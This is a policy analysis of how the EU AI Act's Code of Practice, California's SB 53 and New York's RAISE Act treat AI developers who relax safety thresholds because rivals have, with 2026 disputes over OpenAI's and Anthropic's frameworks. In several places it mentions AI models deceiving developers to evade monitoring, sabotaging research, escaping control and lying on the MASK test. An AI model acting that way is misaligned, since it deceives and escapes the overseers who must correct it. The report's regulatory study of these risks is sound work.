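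A model that can talk a novice through making a pathogen might be among the best in the world when it is released. Three years later it could be far behind, and its provider could argue that Article 55 should no longer apply to it. The fixed compute limit makes this harder, because the provider has to rebut the presumption as long as the Commission leaves the limit unchanged. The argument also doesn't help a company at the frontier. It depends on rivals becoming more capable, so a company can't use it to escape the duties just because a rival has weakened its safeguards.

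Rivals' models can also enter a company's risk assessment through market research. Measure 3.1 requires companies to gather information beyond their own tests, and suggests analysing what other models on the market can do as one method. The company must take its findings into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. A could therefore properly include B's release in its assessment, but the measure does not specify what A should conclude from it. Evidence about other models can also lead to stricter safeguards. For instance, if a similar model is involved in a serious incident or a near miss, the company may have to review its framework and update its report on its own model.

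Commitment 6 goes further by letting a rival's action remove a duty altogether. It requires companies to protect their models from theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when they could download a better one. If B published the parameters of a very capable model, every signatory with a weaker model could drop these protections without changing any tier. This would be true whether or not B had signed the Code or found the risk of its own model acceptable.

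The exemption is narrow in other respects. It covers only protection against theft, not refusals, filters or monitoring, and it applies only to models inferior to the best downloadable one. The Code does not specify whether "inferior" refers to general ability or to dangerous abilities, and a model could be worse at most tasks but better at virology. Under the Code, companies are to interpret its measures in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, so they should probably compare dangerous abilities. Article 55 separately requires companies to keep models secure, and the Commission could find that a company had breached that duty despite the exemption.

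Appendix 2 of the Code lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company can skip outside evaluation of the new model and does not have to publish a summary of its report. The conditions largely prevent a company from using a careless rival's model as the reference. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report on it. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model's design and safeguards, which it will rarely have for a competitor's closed model.

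The new model then has to score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference, including in its safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. A could not use B's model as a reference to justify its own weaker filters, because B's poor filters are a reason to doubt that B's model is acceptable.

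These conditions have one gap. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as a reference without a full assessment, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. A company could therefore compare a new model with an old one that nobody examined closely. But the new model could hardly be more capable than one from mid-2025, so the gap is of little use to companies racing at the frontier.

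### Absolute or marginal risk

The test in Measure 4.2 is whether "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. These words could mean the model's absolute risk, which is all the harm people might do with it, or only its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what people could do without it. In the earlier invented example, A's unprotected model has an absolute risk of about 2 in 1,000 a year, but its marginal risk is close to zero if B has already released an equally capable unprotected model.

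A could reasonably argue for the marginal reading. In everyday speech, a harm that would have happened anyway does not stem from the latest product that could have caused it. The Code's description of weapons risk is also comparative, since it includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and B's model may already have lowered them. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so A might add that help available from much weaker models does not count. The exemption in Commitment 6 also rests on this kind of reasoning.

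The same exemption is perhaps the best evidence for the absolute reading. If companies could always discount a danger that other models already pose, there would be much less need for a special rule about models that are weaker than a downloadable one. The Code has such a rule for theft but not for filters or refusals. It also requires each company to report how its safeguards change its model's risk, but not how that risk compares with the risk from rivals' models. Where the evidence is incomplete, the Code invokes the precautionary principle, which favours assuming that a danger is real.

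Under the marginal reading, two companies could also each use the other's model as an excuse for not protecting their own. If A and B both offer unprotected models, each adds almost nothing to the risk the other already creates. Neither would have to do anything, even though the two models together have made an attack much more likely, so a law meant to reduce systemic risk would stop working once two companies had ignored it.

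The Code's comparative wording does not require this result. Barriers are lowered relative to some baseline, and that baseline can be a fixed date, as it is for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds. With a fixed baseline, B's release does not change the risk that A has to reduce. But the Code does not prescribe a baseline, so A could choose a recent one that included B's model and try to justify it.

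The absolute reading fits the text better, mainly because of the exemption in Commitment 6 and because careless companies could otherwise use each other's carelessness as an excuse. If this reading is correct, OpenAI could use section 4.3 for a model it offers in the EU only if that model's own risk remained acceptable under the weaker safeguards. But neither the Act nor the Code settles the point explicitly. A company that relied on marginal risk would have an arguable case, and the Commission would have to decide whether to contest it.

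### What the Commission could do

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model for testing, require companies to reduce risks, impose fines, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers only when discussion is not enough. In A's case, the Office could begin by asking why the filters no longer needed several weeks of testing.

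If A refused to change course, the Commission might find it easier to act against the model than against the new framework. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure the Commission can request. First, it can ask a company to take action to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but the provision does not mention Article 55. Second, it can ask a company to mitigate a systemic risk, but only if it has already evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level. Third, it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, and the article does not expressly tie this request to an evaluation.

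The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that describes the power to request measures more broadly, as a way to enforce the obligations in general. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but cannot create powers that are not in the articles. The Commission therefore could not easily use Article 93 to make A restore its old tier on paper. It would have to test the model or be ready to keep it off the market.

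The Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives misleading information, denies access to a model, or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros.

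Breaking a promise in the Code is not on this list. The Commission would have to show that A had breached the Act itself, which in practice means showing that A's safeguards were inadequate under Article 55. Since that article gives no figure for acceptable risk, A could reply that it had followed every step of the Code and judged the risk differently from the Commission. It might also argue that it had not been negligent, because it had documented its reasoning so carefully. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

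If a company in discussions with the Commission offers to take particular measures against a systemic risk at EU level, Article 93 allows the Commission to make that offer legally binding. For example, A could offer to restore its weeks of testing. Once the Commission made that offer binding, A would no longer be free to drop the requirement by publishing another version of its framework. This is the nearest the Act comes to fixing a company's level of protection in law. But the company has to make the offer, and only that company is bound by it, so A would have good reason to insist that B accept the same terms.

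The Commission can also learn of problems from others. Under *Article 90*, a scientific panel can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. These companies may know a good deal about how well the model's filters work, but those that benefit from looser filters are unlikely to complain.

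The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. The Commission's marked-up copies show no amendments to Articles 51, 93 or 101, so the classification rule, the powers and the fines are unchanged. Legislators call on the Commission, in the recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), to give the AI Office adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Office will need these resources because it must dispute a company's risk assessment on technical grounds before it can establish that the company has relaxed its safety thresholds too far.

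### Companies that have not signed

Article 55 binds every provider in the class, whether or not it has signed the Code. A provider that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text published by the German consultancy DATUREX. A non-signatory faces the same powers and maximum fine as a signatory.

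But the Code's detailed steps do not bind a non-signatory, which has not promised to define tiers, log its changes or send each new framework to the AI Office within five days. It could relax its safeguards less visibly than A could, and the Commission might have to ask for documents that A would have sent unprompted. However, it must persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate, whereas the Commission has already accepted the Code's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. If the Commission takes a similar view, a non-signatory will struggle to defend anything much weaker.

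Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI have all signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. That chapter covers tiers and acceptable risk, so xAI has made the same commitments on those as the companies that signed the whole Code. The list does not include Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers. The Commission gives no reasons for their absence and adds that some signatures may take time to appear.

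The Commission may be able to narrow the difference between signatories and other companies. Under Article 56, it can approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, although it is unclear what that would mean for a company that had refused to sign. The Commission can also write common rules itself if no code is ready in time or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, but this option appears to be closed for now because the Commission has judged the Code adequate. General validity could bring more companies under the same procedure, but each would still choose its own tiers.

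## What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither state decides how dangerous a model can be before its developer must add safeguards. Developers also choose their own thresholds under the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission can object that the remaining risk is too high, a power that neither state law gives to any official. Under the state laws, a developer can relax a threshold because a rival has done so if it changes its framework first, publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and does not mislead the public about it.

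Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and legislators agreed to amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the final version copies California's text word for word.

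### The duties side by side

Both laws define frontier developers by training compute and place most duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the duties of these large developers, using the statute texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
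|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Publish it and comply with it | The same, but describe it "in detail" |
| **Changes to the framework** | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| **Transparency report** | Publish by the release of each new or substantially modified model | The same |
| **Risks from internal use** | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
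| **Critical safety incidents** | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| **Incidents with imminent danger to life** | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | The same |
| **False statements** | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith | The same |
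| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus a new state office for registration |

Some summaries of the RAISE Act give maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. Those figures come from the text Hochul signed in December 2025, which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes, but are not in the final version.

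The safety framework has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
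- carrying out a cyberattack, or a serious crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

In its transparency report on a new model, the company summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Unlike signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, it does not have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

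The incident deadlines apply only to narrowly defined events. The theft of a model's parameters is a critical safety incident only if it causes injury or death. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. In November 2026, Newsom proposed cutting California's deadline for most incidents to 48 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Neither law treats a decision to relax a threshold as an incident, so the company does not have to file an incident report about it.

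New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the company does not have to show that its model is safe. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The new office can fine a company 1,000 dollars for each day without a statement, or 365,000 dollars for a full year.

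### No capability threshold in either law

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer", and New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase. As under the EU's Code, one company could set a much higher threshold than another, and both could comply by publishing their thresholds and keeping to them.

Companies must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This requirement might push a lax developer towards stricter thresholds, but a company could comply by describing an approach that uses very little of them.

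In their findings, legislators in both states wrote that they intended to increase transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not make due care a duty. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which introduces a report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. Newsom has since recommended that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). His recommendation implies that SB 53 does not already do this.

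### Relaxing a cyber threshold because a rival has

Suppose it is March 2027 and both laws are in force. Under Company A's framework, a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help crosses a threshold, and A may sell it only to vetted security firms. Company B had a similar rule but has dropped it and now sells a comparable model to anyone. A has a new model that crosses its threshold, and A is losing customers to B.

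A's executives decide to relax the threshold so that it covers only models that can break into a power grid. This is lawful in both states. Neither law limits a company's reasons for changing its framework, so A can act purely to keep its customers. That reason would not be acceptable under the EU's Code. A must still follow any procedure that its framework sets for changes. If the framework promised board approval, for example, A would break both laws by skipping it.

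Whether A breaks the law depends more on when it changes the threshold than on why. If A sells the new model to the public while the old threshold still applies, it fails to comply with its own framework, and each state can fine it up to $1 million. A can avoid this by approving the new framework before it sells the model.

Suppose A approves the new version of its framework on 1 March, starts selling the model on 2 March and publishes the new version on 30 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, but for four weeks it sold a model that its published framework did not allow. An attorney general could argue that only the published version counts, because both laws require a company to publish the framework it follows. A could reply that legislators would not have allowed 30 days if a change could take effect only on publication. A's reply seems somewhat stronger, but neither law settles the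 point.

The transparency report makes such a delay risky in any case. It is due by 2 March and must summarise the steps A took to fulfil its framework. If A wrote that the model met the framework without mentioning the change, readers would assume A meant the version on its website. The statement would probably be misleading, and therefore unlawful unless A had made it reasonably and in good faith. A's safest course is to publish the new framework by the day it releases the model.

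A must also publish a justification, but neither law sets a standard for one or lets an official reject it. A could write that its limits protected few people once B's model was on sale and were driving customers away. That statement would be lawful if A believed it on reasonable grounds. A could not lawfully invent tests showing that the old threshold had been too cautious. If the tests were real but had little to do with the decision, the justification might still be misleading, though the Attorney General would probably need internal messages to prove it. A can redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

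Two months later, a customer has A's model attack a hospital chain's computers on its own, causing $1.2 billion of damage. By law, A must report this within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If the customer had closely directed the attack, it might not count as a critical safety incident, because the cyberattack part of the definition applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

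Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a developer liable for the damage its AI causes, but other laws still apply. For example, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging violations of the state's unfair competition law and seeking to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

A would have had to do even less if its framework already contained a competitor clause like OpenAI's section 4.3. It could have used the clause to relax its safeguards without changing the framework, so it would not have had to publish a new version or the justification the laws require for a change. Both laws would still have required A to meet the clause's conditions. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm its rival's lapse and acknowledge the change publicly, and skipping either step would be a violation. SB 53 and the RAISE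 Act can therefore make a company more likely to follow the conditions in its competitor clause, but they leave it free to use the clause.

Even if A broke these rules, the fines would do little to deter it. In the invented game between two developers, each gained $20 million by relaxing its threshold when the other did not. At the maximum fine for each violation, California would have to prove 21 violations to exceed that gain, and New York would have to prove eight. Neither law defines a single violation, so a court would have to decide, for instance, whether each day of selling the model was a separate one.

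### What New York's office could add by rule

New York's new office, DIGIT, is part of its Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office's first full-time employee will oversee the introduction of the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office to write rules that implement the Act and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

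The office could probably require A to submit each new version, perhaps even before it takes effect, because advance notice would be an additional report. A company could more easily challenge a rule that shortened the 30-day publication deadline, because legislators set it.

The office might also specify what it means to describe a threshold "in detail". It could require a company to name the test it uses and the score at which a model crosses the threshold. To relax a threshold, the company would then have to publish a change instead of interpreting vague wording more generously.

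A rule setting the safety threshold would almost certainly exceed the office's powers. The Act lets the office add detail to existing requirements and create new ones for reporting and publication, but it does not limit how dangerous a model can be. The office can recommend such a limit in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, but legislators would have to adopt it.

SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, can accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's. The Department of Technology advises legislators each year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law as hard to update and argues that a federal law should let agencies set and enforce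 standards.

### Help that a rival's model already offers

Both laws exclude certain dangers from the definition of catastrophic risk, including those from information that a frontier model provides if the public can already get it, in a substantially similar form, from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is much the same as a general-purpose model in the EU's AI Act. The definition of a foundation model sets no minimum size, so it includes general-purpose models too small for either law to regulate.

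The exclusion partly reflects the argument from marginal risk. If A's model repeats a passage about anthrax from a library textbook, it adds little to the danger, and A can leave that passage out of its assessment. If the model instead turns scattered research papers into a plan for a novice and answers questions when an experiment fails, that help is probably not available to the public in a similar form.

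Suppose that B's chatbot is the only other source of such a plan. B's chatbot is a foundation model, so the exclusion does not apply, and A cannot use it to leave the danger out of its assessment. Legislators specifically ruled out AI models instead of writing "any other source", so the most natural reading is that a developer cannot use a rival's model as an excuse for ignoring a risk. The EU's Code is less clear on this point.

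But the exclusion affects what A has to assess, and neither law prescribes what A must do about the result. A cannot omit a catastrophic risk from its framework on the grounds that B's model poses the same one. It could, however, record the risk, note that B's model also poses it, and publish that as its reason for relaxing its threshold and accepting more of the risk.

The exclusion also covers only information, not actions such as breaking into a network. In the cyber example, A therefore could not use it, whether it pointed to B's model or to published hacking manuals. A might turn to another exclusion, which covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. If an attacker had used both companies' models, A could claim that the material contribution came from B's.

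A might also rely on the main definition, which requires the model to "materially contribute" to the harm, and argue that its model contributes nothing material if an attacker could have used B's instead. This argument is weaker, because an attacker who follows instructions from A's model has received help from it, even if B's model would have given the same help. Accepting the argument would also make the words "other than a foundation model" almost pointless.

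The case is harder when people copy B's answers onto public websites. A website is not a foundation model, so A could argue that the information is now available from an ordinary source. A court might consider where the text came from, but neither law requires it to. The exclusion could therefore cover more information as the output of poorly protected models spreads online, although personal help from a model would still differ from a static web page.

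### The incentive to promise less

Both laws punish a company for breaking its promises but not for making weak ones, which gives it a reason to promise less. A company's framework might bar the release of a model until outside testers have tried for three weeks to get past its filters and failed. If the company releases the model after two weeks of testing, it has plainly broken its promise. A company that promises only "safeguards appropriate to the risk" could release the same model after two days of testing, and an attorney general would struggle to prove a violation, so the law could penalise only the more careful company.

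The small fines weaken this objection somewhat, because they give a company worth billions little reason to rewrite its framework. Lawsuits and bad publicity may give it more reason. If legislators raised the fines without setting a minimum standard, companies would have more incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

A company can be fined for publishing a framework that ignores a required topic, so it cannot be completely vague. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks as identical, but New York's law includes the words "in detail", which could matter. New York could argue that a framework that only mentions "appropriate" safeguards does not describe them in detail. In California, a company only has to describe how it approaches the subject, so a general account of its process might be enough.

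A company that replaces a precise promise with a vague one must also publicly justify the change if it is material. Customers, journalists and legislators can then compare the two versions. This discourages companies from weakening existing promises, but a new developer that starts with a vague framework never has to explain why it isn't more precise. The public also cannot see the summaries of internal risks that companies send to the state, because both laws exempt them from disclosure.

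SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can go to the Attorney General without showing that the company has violated its framework. A safety tester could therefore report a dangerous model released after two days of testing, however vague the company's promises were.

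This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments reduced the number who qualify, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. SB 53 preserves other employees' rights under general state law to report violations, but a vaguer framework leaves fewer violations for an engineer outside the safety team to report under that law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although New York's Attorney General has a reporting portal for technology workers, as Spangler notes.

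Reputation may restrain companies with cautious customers or staff who care about safety. It did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, and it probably matters even less to a company that never had a reputation for caution. These replies show that vagueness has drawbacks, but none gives the Attorney General a way to act against a framework that is clear and complete but too weak.

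### The duty in SB 1047

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given the Attorney General a way to do that. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revive parts of it, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

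New York's original RAISE bill contained a similar prohibition that is not in the final version. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 also lost safety and liability provisions before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry.

In the cyber example, A could not have escaped SB 1047's duty by rewriting its framework, and it would have gained little by making its promises vaguer. The Attorney General could have argued that selling the model to anyone was unreasonably risky, whatever threshold A had published. But what counts as "unreasonable" is not fixed either. A could have cited B's release as evidence that its own was normal for the industry, and a court would have had to decide how much that mattered. If the bill covered B's model, B would have faced the same duty, and the Attorney General could have taken both companies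 to court.

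## What companies and regulators have done since the laws took effect

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and within eight weeks both companies with competitor clauses had acted in ways that raised doubts about whether it worked. On 5 February, OpenAI released a model that, according to a watchdog group, lacked safeguards its own framework required. On 24 February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's change was almost certainly lawful. Whether OpenAI's release was lawful depends on a passage in its framework that the company calls ambiguous.

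### Anthropic's change under SB 53

Anthropic does not treat its Responsible Scaling Policy as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In December 2025, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law and other regulation, and said the older policy would remain voluntary. On that view, SB 53's 30-day rule on framework changes did not apply in February.

California's Attorney General could dispute this, because the Responsible Scaling Policy also describes how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk. But winning the argument would have made little difference in February. Anthropic published the new version on the day it took effect, with a long post explaining its reasons, and the law would have required little more. Anthropic was therefore free to drop the promise either way.

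When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning transparency practices "quietly" as competition intensified. The law also stops companies from quietly abandoning any safety promise in their statutory frameworks.

In that post, Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. It could have kept the higher levels of its old policy and defined them loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine their purpose.

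The same post describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code as successes of the policy, because all three require companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic evidently did not think these measures had solved its problem with competitors. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as writing that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". This is some evidence that a disclosure law doesn't remove the incentive to relax safety thresholds, since a company already subject to one gave competition as a reason for relaxing them. It isn't conclusive, because a company that simply wanted more freedom could have given the same reason.

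### Anthropic's two frameworks

The table compares the dangers that Anthropic listed when it announced the compliance framework with the thresholds in its voluntary policy.

| Danger | Frontier Compliance Framework (statutory) | Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical and biological weapons** | Covered | One threshold for non-novel weapons, with a commitment to keep ASL-3 protections, and a higher one for novel weapons |
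| **Radiological and nuclear weapons** | Covered | Removed in February |
| **Cyberattacks** | Covered | No threshold |
| **Sabotage by AI and loss of control** | Covered | A threshold for AI systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage, with a commitment to report on their behaviour and on monitoring |
| **Automated AI research** | Not listed separately | A threshold, with commitments on security research, record-keeping and testing |

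Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of attack than its voluntary policy, probably because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them. For each danger, the framework sets out tiers of model capability and describes Anthropic's approach to safeguards. But in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher finds it much thinner than the voluntary policy and argues that its tiers come with no binding safeguards. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

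Anthropic says it keeps two documents so that the voluntary policy can concentrate on the measures it considers most important. That policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not SB 53's numerical definition. Gallagher suspects that Anthropic was trying to minimise what the law could hold it to. Both explanations could be true, and Gallagher's is what one would expect when a law penalises companies for breaking their commitments but not for making weak ones.

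The division between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework could matter if Anthropic broke a promise without changing it first. The voluntary policy commits Anthropic to maintain filters on biological questions. If Anthropic stopped using them and the compliance framework contained no equivalent promise, it would not have violated SB 53's duty to follow its framework. It could still break the law by telling customers that the filters were running, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to the compliance framework.

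OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's Code. The company still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Future disputes may therefore begin over which document binds the company. In February, OpenAI and its critics both argued about the Preparedness Framework, so that question did not seem to arise.

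### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The model passed OpenAI's limits on three sets of tests, which involved professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold but applied the rating because it could not rule this out.

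OpenAI added safeguards against misuse by customers. The Midas Project alleged that the company had not added safeguards to prevent the model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

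OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it acknowledged that the wording could suggest that every internal use of such a model required these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

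If the stricter reading is correct, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it met the requirement. It was monitoring the model's internal use, but only after the model had acted, and it conceded that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard for that use.

Several outsiders preferred the stricter reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

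Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depends on treating uncertainty differently in two areas. It assumed a dangerous cybersecurity ability was present because it could not rule one out. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test, but concluded from substitute tests and its experts' judgement that the ability was absent. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

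The system card also contains some evidence of autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it harder to defend a confident finding that the model lacks long-range autonomy, though it doesn't show that the model could carry out a long plan against its developer's wishes.

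A court that preferred the stricter reading might not excuse OpenAI for an honest mistake, because SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. The exception would probably help OpenAI against a claim that it had misled the public, because the company published its interpretation on the day of release.

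California's Attorney General has not publicly resolved the matter. In February, the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In November, the state sued OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures.

GPT-5.3-Codex was part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding, so competition may have influenced the decision to release it. But OpenAI defended the release with an interpretation of the threshold rather than by pointing to a careless rival. It therefore did not have to meet the conditions that section 4.3 of its framework sets for the second defense.

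More precise wording would not necessarily have prevented the dispute, because a company can still argue about which models a rule covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

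Google faced a similar question on 12 February 2026, when it released an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update materially improves performance. The company told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that it had also run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, Google may also have had to publish a transparency report on 12 February, because SB 53 requires one for each new or substantially modified model.

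### Thresholds that moved in 2026

Anthropic has published five versions of its policy since SB 53 took effect. The table lists the main changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, with the reasons the companies gave.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI interprets a safeguard requirement as applying only to High cyber models that also have long-range autonomy | The wording was ambiguous |
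| 24 February | Anthropic removes radiological and nuclear weapons | None in the policy |
| 24 February | Anthropic adds a threshold for sabotage by AI | Part of the general rewrite |
| 24 February | Anthropic replaces two thresholds for automated AI research with the higher of them | Part of the general rewrite |
| 2 April | Anthropic specifies that this threshold concerns a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear |
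| 26 May | Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel weapons | To reflect the threat more accurately |
| 8 July | Anthropic excludes cases in which AI progress is steady or slowing overall | The threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework | More capable models, and a security breach during testing |

The most significant changes are to the threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, a model crossed the lower of the two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

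If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals acceptable. Under the replacement, a model has to do far more before any duty applies. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

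Under the July revision, AI could do much of the research without crossing the threshold. If growth in computing power slowed while AI tools made up the difference, overall progress would look steady. The threshold's other test is whether AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at up to about five times the cost, which is much harder than doing the work of one entry-level researcher.

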